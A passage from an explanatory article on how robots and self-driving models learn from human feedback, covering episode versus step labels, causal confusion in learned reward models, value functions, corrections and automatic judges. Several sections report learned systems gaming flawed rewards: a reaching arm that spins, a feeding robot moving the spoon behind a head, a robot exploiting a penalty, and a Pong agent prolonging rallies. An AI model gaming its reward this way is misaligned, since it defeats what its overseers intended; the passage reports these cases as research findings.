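|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hang a wrench | 0 | 7 | 45 | 90 |
| Pack syringes | 0 | 90 | 55 | 50 |
| Mesh a gear | 0 | 10 | 80 | 70 |
| Insert a USB-C plug | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Route a cable | 17 | 17 | 0 | 27 |
| All tasks | 3 | 25 | 36 | 52 |

In the wrench task, the arm missed because the program had misjudged the position of the wrench's ring much earlier in the run. Agents with episode reports kept editing the final reaching movement, while skill reports showed the earlier error. In the syringe task, episode reports worked best by a wide margin because the final scene explained the failure. A syringe lying across the opening of the box showed that it was at the wrong angle. Driving and folding laundry differ in much the same way, since only the laundry shows at the end what went wrong.

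Skill reports improved on motion reports partly for reasons other than length. Motion reports omit steps that move nothing, so they leave out what the camera software returned. The agent also organises its program by skill, which makes a skill report easier to turn into an edit. The result fits the idea that feedback should cover a complete manoeuvre instead of a fixed number of seconds.

An episode report also contains much more information than an episode label. It gives positions, orientations and distances, while a passenger's label may be just the word "bad". In a separate condition that was closer to a label, the report gave each episode's outcome, any error message and the point at which the program had stopped. Overall success was 19% with this report, compared with 52% with the full skill report.

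Chen and colleagues tested each program on only ten new layouts per task. For gears and plugs, a program usually solved all ten or none, so the difference between 70% and 80% for gears could be due to very few programs. The large differences for the wrench and the syringes are more convincing, partly because the agents' edits show how those differences arose.

### Reward models that predict answers but teach the wrong behaviour

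A reward model fitted to comparisons has to infer why a run failed from what the preferred runs have in common, whereas a language model can get the reason from a report. The reward model may learn to favour a feature that accompanies success without causing it, which researchers call causal confusion.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) used three simulated robots: an arm that reaches for a target, one that feeds a person with a spoon, and one that scratches an itch. For each task, a program with the true reward function compared whole runs and gave 52,326 answers. A reward model trained on these answers then had to predict answers about new runs, and a robot learned from its rewards.

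| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Robot's success with the learned reward | Robot's success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward function gave the worse robot a higher return than it gave the robot trained on the true reward. The failures therefore came from the reward model, not from poor robot training.

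In the feeding task, nearly all recorded runs approached the mouth from the front. If d is the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, rewards of −d and −|d| are equal everywhere in front of the face, so recordings from there fit both equally well. But ten centimetres behind the mouth, d is −10, so the first reward is +10 and the second is −10. The reward model had learned something like the first, and the robot moved the spoon towards and even behind the person's head.

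The reaching arm learned to fold up and spin. In the recordings, high speed was slightly correlated with high reward, and by spinning, the arm reached speeds far beyond any in the data. When Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds, the arm did far better. Removing inputs didn't help with feeding, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position, which the reward model needs.

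Even a large number of comparisons may cover little behaviour. The 52,326 comparisons include every possible pair of the 324 runs, so comparing every pair again would add nothing about states that none of these runs reached. Labelling every step would not fill that gap either, at least in the feeding example. Step labels would help to separate features that happen to occur in the same runs, but people cannot mark moving the spoon behind the head as bad if no recorded run includes it. Tien and colleagues did not compare labels of different lengths, so their study shows that whole-run comparisons can fail in this way, but not whether they fail more often than shorter ones.

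Rater mistakes made the results worse but did not always lower the reward model's accuracy on held-out answers. One simulated rater skipped every pair in which both runs were bad, as a considerate developer might allow people to do. The reward model predicted new answers at least as well as with an error-free rater, but the resulting robots were far worse.

Missing information has a similar effect. In another test, the feeding robot succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model received everything the rater's answers depended on, but 4.0% of the time when the reward model had no information about the food. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth and spilled the food. A robot with the same limited information succeeded 99.0% of the time when it was trained on the true reward. The robot could therefore do the task without information about the food, but the reward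 model needed that information to learn what the rater wanted.

### Remedies for causal confusion

Performance got even worse when Tien and colleagues tried a version of one possible remedy, penalising the robot for behaviour unlike the recordings. The robot learned to exploit the penalty as well.

Asking for new judgements as the robot changes is more promising. Christiano and colleagues found that reward models did poorly when all the judgements came from the start of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept the ball in play almost endlessly. Raters can mark down such rallies only if they are still giving judgements after the agent starts producing them.

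*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds a reason to each comparison, such as "because it avoids collisions". In the paper's example, a robot should pick up a box large enough to hold toys, but in every comparison the large box is red and the small one is blue. The answers therefore fit a preference for red just as well as one for size.

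The program represents each run as a list of numbers and a reason as a direction in the same space. It splits the run's reward into a part along that direction and a part at right angles to it. Suppose the run with the large red box gets 3 for each part, 6 in total, and the run with the small blue box gets 1 for each, 2 in total. If the reason is size, training makes the first part explain the choice (3 against 1). The stricter version of the method also pushes the second parts towards each other, so that colour stops affecting the reward.

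In simulated tests, some of which swapped the colours, the method predicted preferences up to 1.5 times as accurately as competing methods. The resulting policies did up to twice as well on new tasks. Giving a reason adds information without shortening the behaviour being judged, so it could also help when people judge whole drives. But people have to know why they preferred something. A passenger who blamed the braking for discomfort caused by the steering would mislead the learner more than one who gave no reason.

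*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) relates the problem to one that occurs even without human labels. In the video game CoinRun, the coin is always on the right during training, and agents can learn to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Perfectly accurate step rewards would not prevent this if every training level had the same layout.

### Training on several kinds of feedback

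Most comparisons of feedback types change both the form of the feedback and the length of behaviour it covers. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* simulated six types in ten environments, including three driving tasks: merging, motorway driving and a roundabout. Ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections covered segments of up to 50 steps. The other two were descriptions, which gave a value to a typical state and action, and comparisons of two descriptions.

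The program produced descriptions by sorting similar states and actions into 10,000 groups and labelling each group with its average true reward. These short labels generally led to the best policies and still worked well when the researchers added errors to the feedback. In one environment, with a swimming robot, demonstrations worked better. The researchers conclude that comparisons deserve less special status because other types of feedback matched or beat them in many environments.

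Of these experiments, this one favours single-step labels most, but its result depends on a rater who can give any situation an accurate numerical score. The researchers acknowledge that such descriptions are hard to collect in the real world. Each description also represented a group of similar moments, so 10,000 of them covered the range of behaviour more systematically than 10,000 labels for randomly chosen steps would.

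Combining all six types of feedback did not reliably help. Averaging their reward models worked as well as the best single type for a running robot, but no better than the average type for a walking one. A reward model's agreement with the true reward was a poor predictor of how well the robot trained on it would perform. For a simulated humanoid, rewards learned from demonstrations correlated weakly with the true ones but still led to nearly expert performance.

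Christiano and colleagues changed only the form of the label and kept clips the same length. For the simulated robots, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from each clip's exact total reward, which the program supplied, probably because those totals varied so much in size. Even a perfectly accurate score for a clip can therefore be less useful than a comparison. In the games, neither kind of label was consistently better.

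People can also use per-step feedback to tell the robot how to change an action, for instance by moving further left. *CueLearner* (2025) learns from these labels and needed significantly fewer labels in simulation than a method that uses numerical scores. A person may be able to see which way the arm should have moved even when they cannot decide whether the movement deserves a 3 or a 4.

### Written reasoning and motor commands

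The survey *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (2025) compares outcome and process supervision for language models. It reports that rewarding outcomes makes training more stable, especially in mathematics and programming, where a program can often check the result. In longer tasks, outcome rewards make it hard to tell which steps led to the result, and step rewards give more detailed guidance. The survey recommends combining the two.

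In 2026, Assmus and colleagues trained a language model to write less toxic text, using comparisons of either single sentences or whole passages, with a similar amount of text to judge in each case. As the passages got longer, training on sentences became faster and training on whole passages became slower. Another program scored the toxicity, so this experiment also did not measure human effort.

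These results transfer poorly to robots because a written step is easier to judge than a motor command. A reader can check a line of algebra against the lines before it, at any speed and as often as necessary. A motor command is a set of numbers whose effect depends on friction, grip and the position of nearby objects. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large motor forces from their robot tasks because a person watching a video cannot see those forces.

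Even the visible result of a command may not reveal a mistake until later. *FLORA* (2026), a set of models for robot developers, includes one that grades every half-second of a recording as normal, suboptimal or failed. It uses later images to grade earlier moments. If a later image shows that the robot gripped a cup badly, the moment of the grip gets the bad grade, even if the robot then recovers. When the system grades a long recording in parts, it discards the grades for the last four seconds of every part except the final one, because the part does not show enough of what happened next.

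## How robot developers collect and use human judgements

Developers who train real robots seldom ask people to grade single movements. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) reports that one reward per episode has become the standard choice in many applications of reinforcement learning to robots. A person watches the attempt or looks at the result, and records whether the robot succeeded. Software then works out which movements contributed to the outcome. In many systems, a person can also take the controls when the robot is about to fail.

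### One label for a folded shirt

The company Physical Intelligence uses a method called Recap to train robots that fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes. The policy is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that receives camera images and a written instruction and produces motor commands. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe the procedure:

1. The policy learns from tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations on many robots, and then from demonstrations of the task itself.
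2. The robot attempts the task hundreds of times, and each attempt gets a label for success or failure. During some attempts, an expert watches and takes over by remote control to prevent or repair a mistake.
3. A second network, the value function, learns from all the attempts to predict how much longer the robot will need to finish. It gives very low values to situations that usually end in failure.
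4. Software compares the predictions before and after each action and marks the action as good or bad.
5. The policy trains on all the data, good and bad, with these marks as an extra input. When the robot works, the developers set the mark to "good".

Steps 2 to 5 can then start again with the improved policy.

The robot's arms receive 50 commands a second. An attempt to fold a T-shirt may take up to 200 seconds, so a single label can cover 10,000 commands. Recap uses a fixed rule to convert the label into a reward for each step. Every step gets a reward of −1 except the last, which gets 0 after a success and a large negative reward after a failure. A successful attempt therefore gets a higher total reward if it finishes sooner, although the person recorded only that it succeeded.

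### How a value function shares out the credit

Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that struggles to insert a portafilter, the handled filter that holds ground coffee, into an espresso machine. The mistake may have happened much earlier, when the robot gripped the portafilter at the wrong angle.

For simplicity, suppose the value function predicts the chance of success and has 300 past attempts to learn from. The robot gripped the portafilter straight in 200 attempts and succeeded in 180 of those. In the other 100, the grip was angled and the robot succeeded 30 times. A network that learns to predict the final label from the camera images will predict about 70% at the start, 90% after a straight grip and 30% after an angled one, without anyone having to label the grips.

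In a new attempt, the predictions might change like this:

| What the robot has just done | Predicted chance of success | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 70% | |
| Gripped the portafilter at an angle | 30% | −40 |
| Put it down and gripped it straight | 90% | +60 |
| Locked it into the machine | 97% | +7 |
| Served the coffee | 100% | +3 |

The attempt succeeded, so with its label alone, the crooked grip would get as much credit as everything else. As in RUDDER, the changes in the prediction correct this by showing that the crooked grip was a mistake and that gripping again was the best decision of the run. In the same way, the robot can still learn from the parts of a failed attempt that it did well.

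Recap's value function predicts time instead of probability. The advantage of the next N steps is

A = (rewards in those steps) + V(after) − V(before)

Suppose the robot is expected to need another 60 seconds, so V(before) is −60. If, after five more seconds of work, it is expected to need another 50, the advantage is −5 − 50 + 60 = 5, because it is five seconds ahead of the prediction. If it is expected to need another 58, the advantage is −5 − 58 + 60 = −3. Actions whose advantage exceeds a threshold for the task are marked "good".

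The method depends on what the cameras and joint sensors record. If they do not show the angle of the grip, the prediction cannot drop until the portafilter jams, and the failure is attributed to the insertion rather than the grip. A value function can also learn the same coincidental correlations as the reward models that Tien and colleagues tested.

### What the labels achieved

Amin and colleagues compared the final policy with one that had learned the task only from demonstrations. For espresso and a mixed pile of laundry, practice more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates were above 90% for every task except the mixed laundry, where the researchers measured performance on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. The company also ran the espresso robot for 13 hours without a break.

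The experiment with T-shirts and shorts is the most informative about episode labels because nobody corrected the robot during practice. Over two rounds of 300 attempts each, completions per hour rose by 50%. The success rate passed 90% in the first round, and the second round mainly made the robot faster. The way the policy uses the labels also matters, since two established learning algorithms did far worse when Amin and colleagues gave them the same data. They did not train a robot on human judgements of single steps, so the results show that episode labels are enough for these tasks but not that they are better than judgements of single steps.

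A common objection to judging whole runs is that long tasks provide few labels. A robot can take up to ten minutes to assemble a box, and each round of practice consisted of 600 attempts without help and 360 with corrections. If every attempt had used its full ten minutes, a round would have taken 160 hours of robot time and produced only 960 labels, one for each attempt. Completions per hour fell after the first round and reached twice the original level only after the second.

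The value function reduces this problem because it can train on every moment of an attempt. Demonstrations also help, because a robot that already succeeds fairly often produces a useful mix of successes and failures. Developers can also have the robot practise a short, difficult part of the task separately. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) targets movements such as aligning a screwdriver with a tiny screw. Each attempt takes much less time than a whole assembly, so an hour of practice can produce many more labels.

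### What a success label leaves out

A success label doesn't record how the robot did the task. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a similar gap in demonstrations. A person shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes sometimes close to a laptop and sometimes farther away. The demonstrations don't show whether the distance is unimportant or the person was too busy to control it. A label that records only whether the cup arrived contains even less information about the laptop.

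Developers usually respond by defining success more strictly. In one of Amin and colleagues' tests, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar centred and facing up, from a starting position where the earlier policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, without any corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time. In the espresso task, dropping the portafilter or spilling coffee counts as a failure even if the customer gets a drink. To measure success rates, the company has raters judge several aspects of quality, which the researchers then combine into one label.

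This works well for faults that the developers expect. If nobody thought of the laptop when writing the definition, a robot that nearly knocks it off the table is still counted as successful, and the penalty of 1 point per step may even encourage the robot to take the shorter route past the laptop. Merker and colleagues try to find such omissions by having the robot look for features that varied widely between demonstrations. The robot then names such a feature and asks for more demonstrations that take it into account. In their study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after such an explanation than with no guidance or after only watching the robot.

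### Success detectors and corrections together

Many robots practise for hours, and someone would have to press a key each time they finish the task. Luo, Xu and colleagues replace this key with a small image classifier in their system HIL-SERL, described in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024). An operator first steers the robot for about five minutes to collect roughly 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished one. The classifier learns to tell them apart, usually with over 95% accuracy. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the robot starts to practise. It gets a reward of 1 when the classifier detects success and 0 until then.

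The classifier judges the current situation, not the run that led to it. This is possible because a memory card in its slot, like a finished pile of laundry, shows that the job is done. But accuracy per image can be misleading, because small risks add up over a run. If each image had an independent 1% chance of a false success, a classifier that checks 100 images would accept 63% of failed attempts, though real mistakes tend to cluster in neighbouring images. Luo and colleagues collect extra examples of the classifier's mistakes when necessary.

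During practice, an operator watches the robot and takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or seems likely to fail. The program stores these corrections with the demonstrations, and half of every training batch comes from this combined set. The robot therefore keeps learning from the corrections even when they make up a small part of its experience. Operators intervene often at first but hardly at all by the end of training.

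The trained robots succeeded in all 100 test trials on each of 12 tasks, including inserting a memory card, fitting a timing belt and flipping an object in a pan. Most tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours of practice, and the timing belt took six. Programs that only imitated people succeeded in 49.7% of trials on average, although on most tasks they received a similar number of demonstrations and corrections. The trained robots took an average of 5.4 seconds per task, compared with 9.6 for imitation. Much of this speed comes from the discount factor, which makes later successes worth less. With a factor of 0.99, a success after 50 steps is worth 0.61 and one after 100 steps is worth 0.37.

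Corrections also contributed a lot. Luo and colleagues trained another version that started with 200 demonstrations but received no corrections. Its success rate was 48% for the memory card, 0% for assembling a car dashboard and 100% for flipping the object, a fast movement that is hard to correct. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, the robot failed at all three. Success labels alone may therefore help little if the robot almost never succeeds by itself. Newer systems still use this combination. For example, *ReF-HIL* (2026) starts with 20 successful demonstrations per task and continues with corrections through a 3D mouse.

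### What a correction tells the robot

A correction applies to a particular moment, but the supervisor does not have to judge every moment to give one. It also provides more information than a low score because it shows the robot what to do instead. Some companies collect corrections during normal operations. Physical Intelligence has described robots that pack orders in customers' warehouses, where people step in when the policy fails and their interventions become training data for the next version.

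Recap marks every correction as good, whatever the value function predicts. This assumes that experts always correct well, which Amin and colleagues admit they cannot guarantee. They add that an expert taking over disrupts the robot's work, and that corrections work well for fixing large mistakes but not for improving subtle qualities such as speed.

The assumption is weaker for robots that are hard to steer. An operator who takes over a humanoid has to control its whole body and both hands. *ROVE* (2026) reports that these corrections are often poor, and that a robot that copies them can learn the operator's hesitation and errors. It therefore uses a value function to pick out the useful parts. *BEE* (2026) observes that people are consistent in only some parts of a correction. When inserting a plug, for instance, they might all move it to the same spot but push at different speeds. *BEE*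 learns how consistent people are in each direction of movement and makes the robot follow their example only in the directions where they agree. Across three real tasks and a simulated one, it succeeded 91.2% of the time on average, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods.

Corrections can also distort the value function. Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly steering the robot all the way to success, especially early in training, because the program then overestimates the value of the situations the robot was in. If the robot often grips the portafilter at an angle and the operator always rescues the attempt, all these attempts end in success, and the value function starts to rate a crooked grip as harmless.

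### What silence does and does not tell the robot

TAMER and COACH, early methods in which trainers pressed keys for praise and punishment, learned nothing when the trainer pressed no key. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, argue that this wastes information, because if a supervisor could have taken over and did not, the robot was probably doing well enough.

They describe the decision to intervene with a formula. Before each step, the supervisor compares the value Q of what they would do themselves with the value of what they expect the robot to do. In simplified form,

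P(intervene) = Φ(Q(own action) − Q(expected robot action) − c)

Here c is the effort of intervening, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(−1) is 16%.

Suppose a kitchen robot is moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of the worktop. Stopping the robot is worth 3, letting it continue is worth 1, and c is 1. The supervisor intervenes with probability Φ(3 − 1 − 1), or 84%. If the jar is plastic and the difference between the two values is only 0.5, the probability falls to Φ(0.5 − 1), or 31%. If the jar is glass but the controls are so awkward that c is 3, the probability is Φ(3 − 1 − 3), or 16%.

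MILE trains two networks together, one for the policy and one for what the supervisor expects the robot to do. Training adjusts the networks to predict when the person took over and what they did. MILE doesn't need success labels or rewards because Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people choose better actions more often, so the program can infer differences in value from the probabilities of actions.

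In a test with a real arm, the robot had to push an eight-sided block through a matching hole. Its initial policy could not do this. After four rounds of three supervised attempts each, the robot trained with MILE succeeded 80% of the time, while three other methods that learn from corrections hardly improved. Korkmaz and Bıyık then asked ten people to supervise the robot. They were in control about 30% to 40% of the time, and MILE predicted their takeovers better than an ordinary neural network or a rule that always predicted no takeover. Most participants thought the method was effective enough and learned quickly enough. The study did not compare the effort of correcting with that of labelling.

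In this model, silence means only that intervening did not seem worth the trouble. The robot may not have chosen the best action, and if the controls are awkward, the jar may not even be safe. How much the robot can learn from silence also depends on how closely the supervisor is watching. Suppose that 20% of the robot's actions are bad, and that an attentive supervisor stops 80% of these and 5% of the good ones. Then only 5% of the actions that pass in silence are bad. If a distracted supervisor stops just 20% of the bad actions, the figure rises to 17%. A robot that assumes full attention would be too confident that the actions a distracted supervisor let pass were good.

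Timing is another difficulty. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people may wait for the robot to fail in a recoverable way before they take over, but their model accounts only for the current situation. It also assumes that supervisors know roughly what the robot will do, so the researchers showed participants three attempts beforehand. Someone who trusts the robot too much will intervene late. Late intervention is an even bigger problem for methods such as RLIF, one of their comparison methods, which gives a negative reward wherever a person takes over and zero everywhere else. If the supervisor waited, the penalty falls on a step after the actual mistake.

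When an operator does not correct a robot's action, success labels help to show whether the action was good. Recap and HIL-SERL judge uncorrected actions by how the attempt turned out, rather than treating them as approved, although the operator's rescues can make that evidence less clear.

### Software that judges the run

HIL-SERL needs a new classifier for each task. Several groups are trying to build one judge for all tasks, using vision-language models, which take images and text as input.

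Lee and colleagues trained such a model, RoboReward, to watch a complete attempt and score the final state from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect). Recordings of failures are scarce, so they made examples of failure from recordings of successes. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, for example, becomes a partial failure if the instruction is changed to "put the pepper on the shelf". They also cut successful videos short, before the task was finished.

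They chose five levels after an experiment in three simulated tasks. Robots learned much more slowly from the judgements of a model trained to judge success or failure than from the true labels. When the model was trained to judge progress instead, the robots did nearly as well as with the true labels. Every judgement covered a whole episode, so this is a fairly clean comparison of forms of feedback. But the raters were programs, and a person may find success easier to judge than progress.

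On 2,831 recordings of real robots, the larger version of RoboReward was wrong by an average of 0.665 levels, equivalent to being one level off in about two-thirds of attempts. It narrowly beat GPT-5 mini, at 0.691. The worst of the 22 models was off by 1.607. Lee and colleagues tested general models from 2025, so current ones may do better. But the test probably leaves out many hard cases, because GPT-5 mini had helped to create and filter the artificial examples, and a person then discarded every recording whose score seemed wrong.

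Lee and colleagues also had a real robot arm practise two tasks with rewards from either a person or models. The person reported only success or failure, while the models gave scores from 1 to 5. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

| Judge during practice | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before practice) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
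| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

With so few trials, the gap between the person and RoboReward could be due to chance, but Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics, clearly did worse. It gave full marks to one attempt that left the drawer closed, and only a 2 to another that opened it. It also gave full marks when the monkey was still hanging above the towel. When asked to describe the first video, it wrongly reported that the gripper had closed around the handle and pulled.

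A robot given a score only for the final state must still work out which steps led to it. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of the same name that instead estimates progress at every image in a video. For successful demonstrations, the training labels are based on elapsed time, so an image halfway through the video counts as 50% progress. This rule is crude, because a demonstrator may spend half the time lining up a plug. It doesn't work for failed attempts, in which progress may rise and fall and never reach 100%.

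Robometer therefore also learns from comparisons of longer stretches of behaviour. A successful attempt ranks above a failed one, an attempt at the right task ranks above an attempt at a different one, and a video played forwards ranks above one that partly runs backwards. Software generates all these comparisons, so people don't have to make new judgements. Liang and colleagues tested how well the model's final progress estimates ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. With clock labels alone, the model scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised the score to 0.54, and adding recordings of failures raised it to 0.64. Comparisons of longer stretches can thus make estimates for single moments more accurate.

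RoboReward scored 0.50 at best on the same test, but the measure penalizes ties, which are common with only five levels. On a real arm, Robometer's rewards raised success on one task from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, compared with 55% for RoboReward. On a task with two stages, Robometer reached 70%, while RoboReward stayed at 20%. Robometer's judgements also determined when the robot could move on to the second stage, so each stage was judged separately, which is another way to get more feedback from a long task. Liang and colleagues found that RoboReward often gave full marks when the robot had picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and taught the robot to repeat the mistake.

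Robometer makes mistakes too. Liang and colleagues measured how well it detects failures with the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Robometer averaged 0.81 over seven tasks, against 0.74 for RoboReward. Its worst score, 0.58, was for folding a towel, although folded laundry is the standard example of work that people can check at a glance. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) reports that RoboReward had trouble distinguishing near-successes from successes on three real tasks, so people had to keep intervening and the robot did not improve reliably. The paper's own detector could replace the key press otherwise needed from a person at the end of each attempt. Each of these groups compared its own model with a rival's, and such comparisons tend to favour the tester's model.

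How much labour automatic judges save depends on what else people have to do. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the robot practised for 6,000 steps, with at most 70 per attempt. If every attempt used all its steps, the person gave only about 86 labels to raise success with the monkey from 5% to 75%. Robometer removed the need for these labels, but somebody still had to put the objects back between attempts, and could have labelled each attempt then by pressing a key. Automatic judges save more work when a developer has a large archive of unlabelled recordings, or a robot that can put the objects back itself.

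## How self-driving developers collect and use human judgements

If a self-driving car makes ten decisions a second, a 20-minute drive has 12,000 steps. Suppose the car nearly hits a cyclist, the near miss lasts one second, and the passenger labels the drive "bad". The label applies to all 12,000 steps, although the near miss takes up only ten of them. A learning algorithm that spread the blame evenly would assign more than 99.9% of it to harmless driving.

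Robots can learn from a single label for a long run. Physical Intelligence's robots learned to fold T-shirts from one label for up to 10,000 motor commands. But a near miss, unlike a badly folded shirt, leaves no trace at the end of the run, and a competent car has few near misses to learn from. If one drive in 100 contained a near miss, 300 20-minute drives would take 100 hours and produce about three drives labelled bad.

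Difficult driving situations are rare. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) at the robotaxi company Waymo searched logs of 6.4 million miles of driving for scenes such as animals on the road or cyclists losing control. Software picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of these, or roughly one mile in every 3,100 searched.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists many criteria for judging driving: progress, travel time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the car, the passenger's experience and effects on people outside. Studies of passenger comfort cover only the passenger's experience and don't collect ratings from people outside the car, such as a pedestrian who has to jump back onto the kerb.

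Published driving systems therefore mostly learn from judgements of short plans or selected events. This suits end-to-end driving models, neural networks that turn camera images directly into a planned path for the next three to five seconds. Such a plan often has only five to eight positions, so one rating covers a handful of outputs instead of 12,000. A plan lasts as long as a clip, but the learner can treat it as a single action. However, the rating reflects little of what happens after the plan ends.

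### Rating plans at a critical moment

Waymo's public dataset contains 4,021 recordings of difficult situations, each 20 seconds long. Human ratings are available for 479 of them, and Waymo keeps further ratings hidden for testing. Xu and colleagues describe how trained raters produce them:

1. The rater watches the whole recording and picks the earliest moment at which the critical event is visible and the car has to make an important decision, such as slowing down or giving way.
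2. A prediction model generates up to 64 possible five-second plans from that moment. Software sorts them by speed, acceleration and lane changes, and usually shows the rater fewer than 12.
3. The rater selects three plans. At least one has to be good, and the others should show different and possibly worse behaviour.
4. Each plan starts with 10 points. The rater deducts 2 for a problem with safety, traffic law or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. If a plan has several faults, the rater may deduct more.

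Raters watch 20 seconds but judge only five, so they have context that a five-second clip would lack. They can also see what other road users did next, which the car could not know. However, those road users do not react to the plan, so a plan to pull out in front of a bus may look like a collision even if the bus driver would have braked in time.

With fixed deductions, raters don't have to decide each time how to weigh safety against efficiency, but the trade-offs can be odd. Under the basic rule, a plan whose only fault is being unsafe scores 8, the same as a safe plan that brakes unnecessarily and makes slow progress. That is above the minimum of 6 that Xu and colleagues set for a safe and feasible plan. Serious mistakes usually break several rules at once, which lowers the score further.

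A new driving model will rarely produce exactly one of the three rated plans. Xu and colleagues therefore calculate a Rater Feedback Score from how close the new plan comes to each of them:

score = s × 0.1^max(e − 1, 0)

Here s is the human rating of a reference plan, and e is the new plan's position error divided by the error allowed. For a car going 40 kilometres per hour or more, the allowed error is 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise after three seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five seconds. The program uses the larger of the sideways and lengthwise ratios as e and takes the best score among the three references. It then averages the results for three and five seconds and raises any final score below 4 to 4.

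Suppose the best reference plan has a rating of 10, and the new plan is 1.5 metres to one side of it after three seconds and 1.8 metres after five. The new plan scores 10 × 0.1⁰·⁵, or 3.2, at three seconds and 10 at five seconds. If no other reference gives a better score, the average is 6.6.

Because the minimum score is 4, a plan that copies a reference rated 1 gets a 4, the same as a sensible plan that no rater considered. Training on this score therefore would not teach a learner to favor the sensible plan.

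Xu and colleagues compared the score with a more common measure, the average distance from the path the human driver took. Across 19 models, the two were only mildly related. Some models stayed close to the driver's path but scored poorly, and others did the reverse. The new score also rose from 7.14 to 7.39 as the researchers added features they expected to help, such as images from more cameras. These checks make the score plausible, but neither involved asking people to rate the models' own plans.

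### What the ratings add to imitation

In *Poutine*, Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) used the ratings to train a driving model. They first trained it to imitate human driving from 94 hours of recordings, then trained it further on the 479 rated scenes. The model generated eight plans for each scene, with the Rater Feedback Score as the main reward.

The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each plan with the others for the same scene:

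advantage = (plan's score − average score) / standard deviation

If four plans score 9, 7, 7 and 5, the average is 7 and the standard deviation is about 1.4. Training makes the plan that scored 9 more likely and the plan that scored 5 less likely, and the other two have an advantage of zero. Plans are compared only with others for the same scene, so an easy junction does not raise a mediocre plan's advantage. Every part of a plan shares the same advantage, but each plan contains only five positions, one per second.

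Practice raised the model's score on Waymo's hidden test from 7.91 to 7.99. The gain is small partly because the model had little room to improve. After imitation alone, it scored 8.12 on the rated scenes, where the human drivers' own paths scored 8.13. Rowe and colleagues also trained a version on 416 of the scenes, and it improved on the other 63, so the model had not just memorised the ratings. Still, most of its skill came from imitation, and the test used the same kind of score as the training.

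Xu and colleagues argue that this reward works better than distance from the human path, because AutoVLA, a model trained with that distance as its reward, improved less from reinforcement learning than their own model did. The two models were also trained on different driving data, so the difference in improvement may not be due to the reward.

*VL-DPO* (2026) describes a way to use the ratings without a numerical reward. The model first imitates the highest-rated plan for each scene. It then learns from pairs of plans in which a vision-language model, not a person, chose the better one. Its Rater Feedback Score was about 12% higher than the original model's and 4% higher than that of a version trained only on the highest-rated plans. The 4% gain is the better estimate of what the comparisons added.

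### Learning an aggressive driving style

Ratings can also teach a car a particular driving style. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, present TrajHF, a system from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, Tsinghua University and other institutions. They argue that a model trained on ordinary driving mostly learns the most common behaviour. A car using such a model may wait behind a slow vehicle because most drivers in the data did, even if its owner would overtake.

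The researchers first tried to label driving styles by hand, but this was inefficient because most moments do not reveal a style. They then looked at times when human drivers had taken over from the automated system. They sorted these takeovers into six classes, such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative", and used them to build rules or models that find similar scenes in a large archive.

Within each scene, software looks for the frames in which the driver starts to change speed or direction, so that the label comes neither before the relevant action nor after it is under way. People check a random sample and can revise the definitions. The resulting dataset contains 4,489 clips of aggressive driving, with 78,041 frames.

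TrajHF uses a diffusion model, which starts with random numbers and turns them into a plan in ten steps, guided by camera images, laser measurements and the car's recent movements. Each plan has eight positions over four seconds. The model first learned from up to six million samples of ordinary driving. During fine-tuning, it generated eight plans for each aggressive scene, and a program rewarded each plan roughly as follows:

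reward = −0.5 × (average distance from the human's path) − 0.5 × (distance from its final point)

GRPO then made the closer plans more likely. Because the new dataset was small, the researchers added a second objective to help the model retain its earlier behaviour.

The "human feedback" in the paper's title came from drivers, who drove and took over from the system, and from annotators, who helped identify the driving style. The reward measures how well a plan imitates one recorded path, and the training used no human comparisons between plans.

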